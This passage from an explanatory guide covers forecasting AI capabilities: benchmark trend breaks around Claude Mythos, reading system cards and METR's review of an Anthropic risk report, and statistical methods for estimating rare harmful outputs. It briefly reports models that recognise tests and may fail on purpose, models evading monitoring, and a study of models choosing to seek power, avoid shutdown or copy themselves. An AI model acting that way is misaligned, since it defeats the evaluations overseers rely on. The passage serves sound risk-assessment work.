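Here *y* is an index score or the logarithm of a time horizon, *b* is the old slope and *t*₀ is the date of the break. The term in brackets equals 1 from that date and 0 before it, so *c* is the size of the jump and *d* is the change in slope. After a pure jump, later models stay a fixed distance above the old line, whereas after a change in slope that distance keeps growing. One model after the break isn't enough to tell the two apart, because many combinations of *c* and *d* fit a single point.

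A better fit is not enough to show that the trend broke. One commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected that an extra parameter can always remove the error on the last data point. Searching for the best break date makes the fit even more flexible. It is safer to fit trends with and without a break to the earlier AI models' results and see which better predicts the later ones.

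Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well a single straight line and a line with a break fit progress on four measures. Three sped up when reasoning models arrived, with a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change.

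A break in the trend of the industry's best score may also come from a single company. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist examined the Epoch index company by company and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so someone who multiplied the two breaks together would have wrongly expected progress at four times the original pace.

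### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and held it back from general release. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's index, compared with about 153 for Opus 4.6. At the previous rate of roughly 15.5 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months.

Measurements of Mythos's time horizon were inconclusive. METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates were already imprecise for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its central estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Mythos, Todd inferred a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around 6 hours from Anthropic's index, but nobody could check the 40-hour figure because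 the longest task in the set was 30 hours.

Outside estimates put Mythos on trend in the Epoch index, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. Todd suspected that the two indices contained different kinds of tests. A reader replied that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, which the outside estimate had converted so that models from OpenAI and Google could be included. If so, the results are consistent, because Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but about on trend for the industry as a whole.

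That would support one of the explanations Todd considers, that Anthropic was catching up. The others are:

- **An unusually large training run.** Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that training took about 10²⁷ operations. In December, however, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. McCandlish didn't name Mythos, so this weakens the explanation without ruling it out.
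- **General skills at long tasks.** A model that has learned to plan and to correct its own errors over weeks might manage months as well. In that case the acceleration should continue.
- **AI speeding up the research.** Anthropic's staff reported large gains in productivity, but Todd calculated that the help available from earlier models was too small to explain the jump. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

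In April there was not enough data to distinguish between these possibilities. Anthropic calculated a new slope of 28.8 points a year if the break came at Opus 4.5, and 67.4 if it came at Opus 4.6. Extending those slopes for a year from Mythos gives scores of about 190 and 228, while a jump followed by the old pace gives about 177. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

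Later models narrowed the range. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend, which counts against a sudden acceleration across everything Anthropic was building. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, because Opus is a smaller line. In November, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the index with several more models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted well. This agrees with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which argues against a jump alone. Todd had favoured a fluke or a large training run, but on the later evidence neither is a full explanation.

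Mythos drew most attention for its skill at hacking. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't check this without the training data. If this is true, forecasters can't rule out a dangerous ability just because no company is aiming for it. They could still have expected this one from the trend in coding, though not when it would arrive, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing one.

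### When the measurements run out

METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but its February progress report described even the new set as nearly saturated. When a model passes almost every task, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. Longer tasks would raise that bound, but they are expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that the human work for 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people timed on each, would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. After two more doublings in the length of task that models can complete, METR would need 128-hour tasks.

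ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a test can go from too hard to nearly solved. It puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

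Suppose a score of 0.5% had risen to 70.3% over those eight months along a smooth S-shaped curve. It would have taken four months to reach 10% and four more to reach 70%, so a government that began preparing when models reached 10% would have had only four months to do it. In March, a forecaster could not have known from the scores whether the rise would take eight months or five years. The choice of harness also affected the results, with the adapted setup adding 30 points to the same model's score.

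Once a test is published, developers can also work on improving their scores on it. Some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may come from work on that kind of puzzle, so other abilities may not have improved as fast. For comparison, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation for METR's own researchers. The researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

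Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's real work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons on OpenAI's real work also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Some of the gap is expected because real work is messier than METR's tasks. The exact ratios are also uncertain because the extrapolated horizons were converted from the Epoch index, not measured directly. Even so, long, untidy projects, including most serious crimes, will probably become possible later than the benchmark trend suggests.

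Some abilities have no public series of measurements. Kaplan proposes that companies track general ability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two matter greatly for severe risks, but outsiders have only scattered figures for them. There is also no long public record of how well models help a novice in a biology laboratory or manage a group of people over several months. A forecaster can extend the trend in general ability and assume that these abilities move with it, but that assumption adds uncertainty, so the forecast range should be wider.

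### What an arrival date says about tail risk

Trends are most useful for estimating when an ability may arrive, and therefore how long people will be exposed to it. Suppose a kind of attack would take an expert 200 hours and becomes a real danger once a public model can succeed in half of its attempts. Starting from 27 hours, 200 hours is 2.9 doublings away, so the ability would arrive after about 8 months at the shortest doubling time in the table and 20 months at the longest. Over the next two years, people would be exposed for 16 months in the first case and 4 in the second. If the monthly chance of a severe attack were the same in both, the total risk would be about four times as high in the first. A forecaster who used only the central trend would miss much of that difference.

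The 50% mark is a convention and may be the wrong threshold for a particular harm. An attacker who can easily retry and see whether an attempt worked might accept a 20% success rate, since at least one of five independent tries would then succeed about two-thirds of the time. But as GPT-5's results show, an agent may always fail at some tasks while always succeeding at others of the same length, and more tries won't help with the tasks it always fails.

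Forecasters cannot calculate the monthly chance of an attack from a doubling time alone, because it also depends on attackers, safeguards and defences. Defenders can use the same models, so an ability that arrives early could even lower the risk for a hospital that uses it to find and repair its weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

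## Reading system cards, risk reports and capability tests as evidence

Forecasters can use trends to estimate when an ability may arrive, but they also need to know whether an existing model has it. Most of the public evidence for this comes from the developer's own system cards and risk reports. In both, the company usually describes a test, states what score would be worrying, reports the result, and then concludes that the model is above or below a capability threshold.

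A risk report combines many such arguments. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reader who doubts one claim has to work out how much of the conclusion depends on it.

### A chapter on biological weapons, test by test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. The section on chemical and biological weapons uses two thresholds:

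- **CB-1:** the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

Anthropic treated the model as having crossed CB-1, as a precaution, and concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. These were the main results:

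| Test | Benchmark | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Treating the model as CB-1, though 0.81 is barely a pass |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 | Broad specialist knowledge, which CB-2 requires but which isn't enough for it |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | One pathogen | Very little, because the grading can pass designs that wouldn't work |
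| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people, then the best of them | Above the 75th percentile | One skill that a weapon designer would need |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | A specialised protein model | Above it | Another such skill |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | None stated; 4 means "world-leading expert" | Biologists' median of 2; nobody gave a 4 | The conclusion that the model is below CB-2 |

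The model passed at least the lower benchmark on both automated tests for CB-2 (the RNA and virus-shell tasks), so those results can't support Anthropic's conclusion, which rests mainly on the findings of people who worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, gave overoptimistic plans until challenged, and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

That evidence is relevant, but there isn't much of it. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Because the ratings differ so much, they probably reflect the experts and their scenarios as well as the model's ability.

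One exercise, however, is evidence that the model can stand in for an ordinary specialist, but CB-2 is about replacing world-leading ones. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell plant disease specialists' plans from general microbiologists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though specialists still caught some details that the model missed.

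Small differences between models' scores mean little here. Anthropic had recently updated the virology question test, and which of two models scored higher depended on the version. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one.

It is also unclear what expert rating would have changed the conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about the next card, in which no plan produced with the new model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but doubts that this way of testing would reveal in advance when a later model crosses the threshold. Without a stated cutoff, readers can't tell how close a score of 3 is to that threshold.

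### How far a result should move a forecast

To use a published result, a forecaster needs to compare how probable it would be if the model had the capability with how probable it would be if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{capability present})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{capability absent})}$$

Multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it.

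Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task, and the company then reports that the model failed its test. Suppose also that a model with the capability would fail this test 30% of the time because of weak elicitation, while a model without it would always fail. The likelihood ratio is 0.3, so the odds fall from 0.111 (1 to 9) to 0.033, a probability of 3.2%. The failure is reassuring, but it doesn't settle the question.

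The answer depends heavily on the 30%, which companies almost never publish:

| Chance that a capable model fails the test | Probability of the capability after a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

A second failed test would lower the 3.2% to about 1% if the two tests could go wrong only for unrelated reasons. If the same poor harness would spoil both, the probability stays at 3.2%. A system card with ten reassuring results from one set-up may therefore provide little more evidence than a card with two.

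### Signs that a reassuring result is weak

Weak elicitation usually shows in the description of the set-up. The signs are a small budget of time or tokens, an early version of the model, and refusals from a version that was supposed to have no safeguards. In the exercises for the Mythos 5.1 card, experts generally used an earlier version without safeguards, which occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspected that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. In the RNA task, the standard set-up gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens. With 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight graded reports of an older model's attempts, it did better on every measure, so the standard scores didn't show the best it could do.

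The number of trials is often in a caption or a footnote. Anthropic ran the RNA task eight times per model. A model that succeeds at a task on 10% of attempts would fail all eight 43% of the time, so if we initially gave a 10% probability that a model was this capable, and otherwise expected it to always fail, eight failures would lower that probability only to about 5%.

Saturated tests no longer separate one strong model from another. Companies often admit that a test is saturated when they drop it or give it less weight. Anthropic didn't run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the highest human baselines on many of them. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive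 because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. That may well be right, but if Anthropic would have accepted a low score as reassuring, then no score on the test could have counted as evidence of danger.

Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it, and a capable model could fail on purpose. A company may report how often its model recognises tests without reporting how much this changes its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found this gap in the Mythos 5.2 card, where Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts from an audit of the model's behaviour, investigators found internal signs that treating the situation as a test had shaped one of its choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These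 audits examine conduct, so the 43% does not measure how often the model deliberately fails capability tests.

Companies may use staff surveys when their tests are no longer enough to measure a model's capabilities. Readers can recognise survey results by phrases such as "respondents estimated" or "does not seem close", especially if the company doesn't publish the question. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. In an earlier METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about a fifth faster when it had made them about a fifth slower. Surveys can still reveal problems that no benchmark covers, but their numbers are poor evidence of whether a model has crossed a precise threshold.

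Selective reporting is hardest to see in a single document. Suppose a company runs five independent tests, each of which a capable model would have a 30% chance of failing, and publishes only one that the model failed. A capable model would have an 83% chance of failing at least one, so the published failure lowers a 10% prior that the model is capable only to 8.5%. To look for selective reporting, readers can compare a system card with its previous edition and check for missing tests, new measures, or a switch from average to best scores.

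Such changes can be harmless. Anthropic added new measures to the RNA task because they separated recent models better, and it kept applying its benchmarks to the old measures. One of its charts leaves out attempts that scored below the human median, but that makes the model look more capable.

A summary by outside evaluators may also reflect the company's influence. METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit its summary for the Mythos 5.2 card, although METR signed off on the final version. The findings also relied partly on information from Anthropic and dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before METR published them.

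### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In a review published in May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

Most of Anthropic's automated autonomy tests for Opus 4.6 were saturated, so its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, a reader couldn't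 have concluded that the risk was very low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several things that could have lowered the survey answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave answers other than the lowest to clarify what they had meant, but did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

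Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was fifteen answers of "less than 50%" and one missing answer. METR rated this a significant issue in its original review. It also wrote an updated version without that criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it recommends that readers use the original.

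The argument had two larger gaps. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably correct but needed evidence. Anthropic also assumed that the risk was low if AI couldn't fully automate research. METR objected that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and did all the engineering while people chose the direction.

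METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the original report, and says it would probably have disagreed without it. METR's tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research on its own in the most important fields, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating any of those fields. Anthropic's private answers, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but weren't enough by themselves.

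The same formula applies to the months of public use. Suppose there would be an 80% chance of a credible report within that time if the model could automate a field, and false reports are rare enough to ignore. The lack of reports would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lower a 10% prior to about 2%. But nobody had this evidence when Anthropic released the model, and outsiders never get it for a model that stays internal. The review didn't cover the stronger Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced before METR published it.

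METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking measures such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power, which might give earlier warning. METR had been less critical in March, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that another Anthropic report generally presented its evidence clearly.

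### Indirect signals

The changes a company makes also reveal something about its models, but they are usually weaker evidence than a good test, because a company can make the same change for several reasons.

Changed wording is strong evidence when the company explains it and weak otherwise. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The change therefore reflects less confidence in how the models behave rather than a jump in ability. In June, Anthropic had changed "low" to "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only because the summary didn't match the main text.

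A raised or dropped threshold deserves more attention, particularly if a new model was about to cross the old one. "Below the threshold" can mean different things in two documents. In its February survey, Anthropic asked about replacing an entry-level researcher. In September, one condition for crossing the threshold was that models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is much harder. Under the September card, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress also counted as crossing the threshold, even without full replacement, which covers one of the gaps METR had found. A changed threshold can have an innocent explanation, because companies often find that an early one was vague or measured the wrong thing.

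A postponed release is weak evidence that a model is dangerous unless the company gives a reason. The company may instead be short of chips, fixing bugs or waiting for a better model. Suppose a company delays 40% of releases when it has found a dangerous ability and 20% when it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a delay raises a 10% prior probability of a dangerous ability to 18%. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than Mythos. The report is good evidence that a stronger model existed, but not that Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was more informative because the company said that the model had fallen short in alignment tests.

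A company loses customers when it restricts a release, so a restriction is a stronger sign of concern than a warning alone. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites their observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. A restriction can also be good publicity, or a way to ration a model that is expensive to run.

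New safeguards are moderately strong evidence of concern when they block legitimate customers. Anthropic put wider biology safeguards on Mythos 5 and 5.1 than on weaker models, even though it judged both Mythos models to be below CB-2. A forecaster could reasonably infer that the company thought the threshold was near, although it may just have wanted a wider safety margin. Looser safeguards are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update after which biology questions sent users to a weaker model about 85% less often. The update was meant to stop blocking harmless questions, so it isn't evidence that the model had become less capable.

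A company's announcement that it has safeguards doesn't show that they cover every use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later disclosed that its filters for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

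## Estimating how often a rare behaviour will occur in use

Suppose a company tests a model 10,000 times and finds no dangerous answers. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

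The second line follows because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 10,000 clean trials the bound is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower it to one failure in a billion uses, a tester would need three billion clean trials.

The true rate may be far below the bound. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a behaviour is much rarer than one in *n*, a sample of *n* almost always contains no examples. Such a sample can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A forecaster who wants an estimate of the true rate has to learn more from each query than whether the behaviour occurred.

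### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities, the chance that each query produces the behaviour, to forecast failures that their test was too small to contain. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

1. Draw *m* test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
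2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). Riskier queries get higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate *S*(*ψ*), the share of all queries that score at least *ψ*, as the query's rank divided by *m*. Then fit a straight line, ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *a* is the slope and *b* the intercept.
4. Choose the number of queries in use, *n*, and extend the line to the score that one query in *n* should reach, *Q*<sub>ψ</sub>(*n*). Convert that score back to a probability, *Q*<sub>p</sub>(*n*).

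The last step uses two formulas:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a} \qquad\qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

One reason to expect a straight line is an analogy with the scaling laws for pretraining loss. Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more queries and keeping the riskiest is, like training, a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. Extreme value theory gives broader support, because the distribution of the maximum of many draws tends towards one of three standard shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has the straight-line tail that the method relies on.

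In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the tenth riskiest has one of 10⁻⁸, so their scores are −2.63 and −2.91. Fitting the line to only these two points, to keep the arithmetic short, gives *a* = −8.00 and *b* = −27.92. For 100,000 queries, ln *n* is 11.51, so *Q*<sub>ψ</sub> is −2.05 and *Q*<sub>p</sub> is about 0.0004.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one of them should reach |
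|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% |
| 1 million | 0.3% |
| 1 billion | 9% |

*Q*<sub>p</sub>(*n*) is a typical value for the riskiest of *n* queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the riskiest query will exceed it about 63% of the time.

If the same line held at every scale, a billion uses with a different query each time would produce about 30 failures in total. Multiplying the average probability in the test by a billion would give only about 2, because nearly all the expected failures come from queries riskier than any of the 1,000 tested.

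The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the riskiest test query had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the two-point forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 0.04% to about 1%. Fitting ten points reduces the influence of each one, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their results still depend on which queries are in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each chemical and agent. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000, and in one set of tests with up to 500,000.

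They also studied "misaligned" choices by an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). In multiple-choice questions, the model could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

The simpler baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecast of the extremes depended mostly on queries of ordinary risk. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

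| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, dangerous substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50, but the probabilities ranged over dozens of orders of magnitude, and some large misses concerned events that would practically never happen. The forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. That figure was 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so its errors were more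 often on the cautious side.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence, but a real user would accept any wording that worked. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key ingredient or step. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer for any one query were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%.

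The tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues argue that this extends the line only slightly further on their graph's logarithmic axes. But a billion queries may include kinds of request that were absent from the first million, and the line contains no information about those.

### When the test misses a kind of failure

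Schwarzer and Niekum worked out when the extrapolation should succeed. The tail has to be close to a straight line on the scale the method uses, and the test has to be large enough to reach that part of the tail. When both conditions hold, the way the method fits a line to a handful of top-ranked results tends to make it overestimate the worst case, which is safer than underestimating it.

The forecast can instead be too low when a rare group of queries is much more dangerous than the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum gave a small language model a password and told it never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts would usually contain none of these attacks, while a "deployment" of 891 would contain about three. In one illustration from a simpler version of the game, extrapolating the line gave the worst prompt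 about a 35% chance of success, but its actual chance was about 93%.

At the scale of a commercial model, the error could be tens of thousands of failures. If one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the trick. The tester might then forecast 30 failures in a billion uses, as in the example above, when the true number would be about 50,000. Fitting more of the top scores or using a more flexible curve wouldn't help, because none of the test queries used the trick.

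The 3/*n* bound is much less precise but doesn't have this weakness. After 1,000 clean trials, it allows up to 3 million failures in a billion uses, well above the 50,000. A forecaster should report both numbers and explain that the lower one depends on the shape of the tail.

Schwarzer and Niekum scored real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT, on measures such as the toxicity of the text and the length of the answer. They used 5,000 conversations as the test and 50,000 as the deployment. The method's forecasts were too high for toxicity and length but too low for one measure of how improbable the text was, so a correction learned from one behaviour may make the forecast for another worse.

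A developer can also change the model to make its failures easier to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned their model so that its worst failures followed the line more closely, which cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. The fine-tuning also made the password much harder to extract. The main experiment used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and an artificial mixture of prompts, so this is an early result.

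### Importance sampling

Extrapolation still requires good estimates of elicitation probabilities, and measuring a one-in-a-million chance by asking the same question repeatedly is slow. Importance sampling is a shortcut. The tester alters the model so that it misbehaves often, samples from the altered version, and then gives each harmful answer less weight according to how much more likely the alteration made it. The estimate is

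$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are *k* answers from the altered model, *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the altered model's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

If 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the alteration made each of them 20,000 times more likely, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 100 ÷ 20,000 ÷ 500, or one in 100,000. A tester sampling the original model directly would need about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

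Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this method to whole answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They produced the altered models by steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. On five small open models, their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

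Their brute-force results also show that trying each request only once can miss many failures. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, only 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% had produced at least one. More sampling also changed how models compared, as Llama 3.1 8B failed on no more requests than Qwen2.5 7B when each answered once, but on more of them after 1,000 samples.

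Importance sampling can fail without any visible sign. If the altered model almost never gives some harmful answer that the original can give, the sample will probably miss that answer and the estimate will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum make the related objection that building a good altered model generally requires knowing where the failures are.

#### Searching over inputs

Wu and Hilton began this research with a slightly different problem, estimating how often a random input would make a model produce one particular token when the model always chose its most likely token. They used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on more than four billion inputs of each kind, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

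Importance sampling worked best. It searched for inputs that triggered the token and corrected for how unusual those inputs were. The alternative method recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a statistical distribution to it, and calculated how much of that distribution would produce the token. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

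Wu and Hilton nevertheless see promise in methods that estimate a behaviour's probability without finding an example of it. A cryptographic hash function, for example, outputs strings that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but the probability that a random input will produce it is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also argues for such methods, for use on models that might hide their worst behaviour from anyone searching for it.

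In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the input search often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Their method moves step by step through the model's internal activity towards the region that produces the token. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the earlier activity-based method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method did better because its estimates were usually too high. A regulator worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer the earlier method for that reason. All of this work concerns single tokens from tiny models, so nobody knows how well it would apply to a frontier model doing a long task.

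#### Nudging a model towards rare answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a technique from physics that doesn't require altering the model. They start with one answer, cut it short and have the model write a new ending. A rule that favours more extreme answers then accepts or rejects the new version, and the process repeats. They can work out how rare each kind of answer is in normal sampling by combining runs that favour extreme answers more and less strongly.

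*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it would produce text that was very hard to read. According to the paper's conference summary, 8 million generations were enough to study answers with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the estimates considerably, but the researchers thought the order of magnitude was probably right.

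Difficulty of reading varies by degrees, so the method in this experiment could move towards it gradually. Safety tests often lack this advantage. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, such as giving a working recipe for a poison, the researchers would need a graded measure that rises as the model gets closer to the behaviour.

### Users who adapt and models that change

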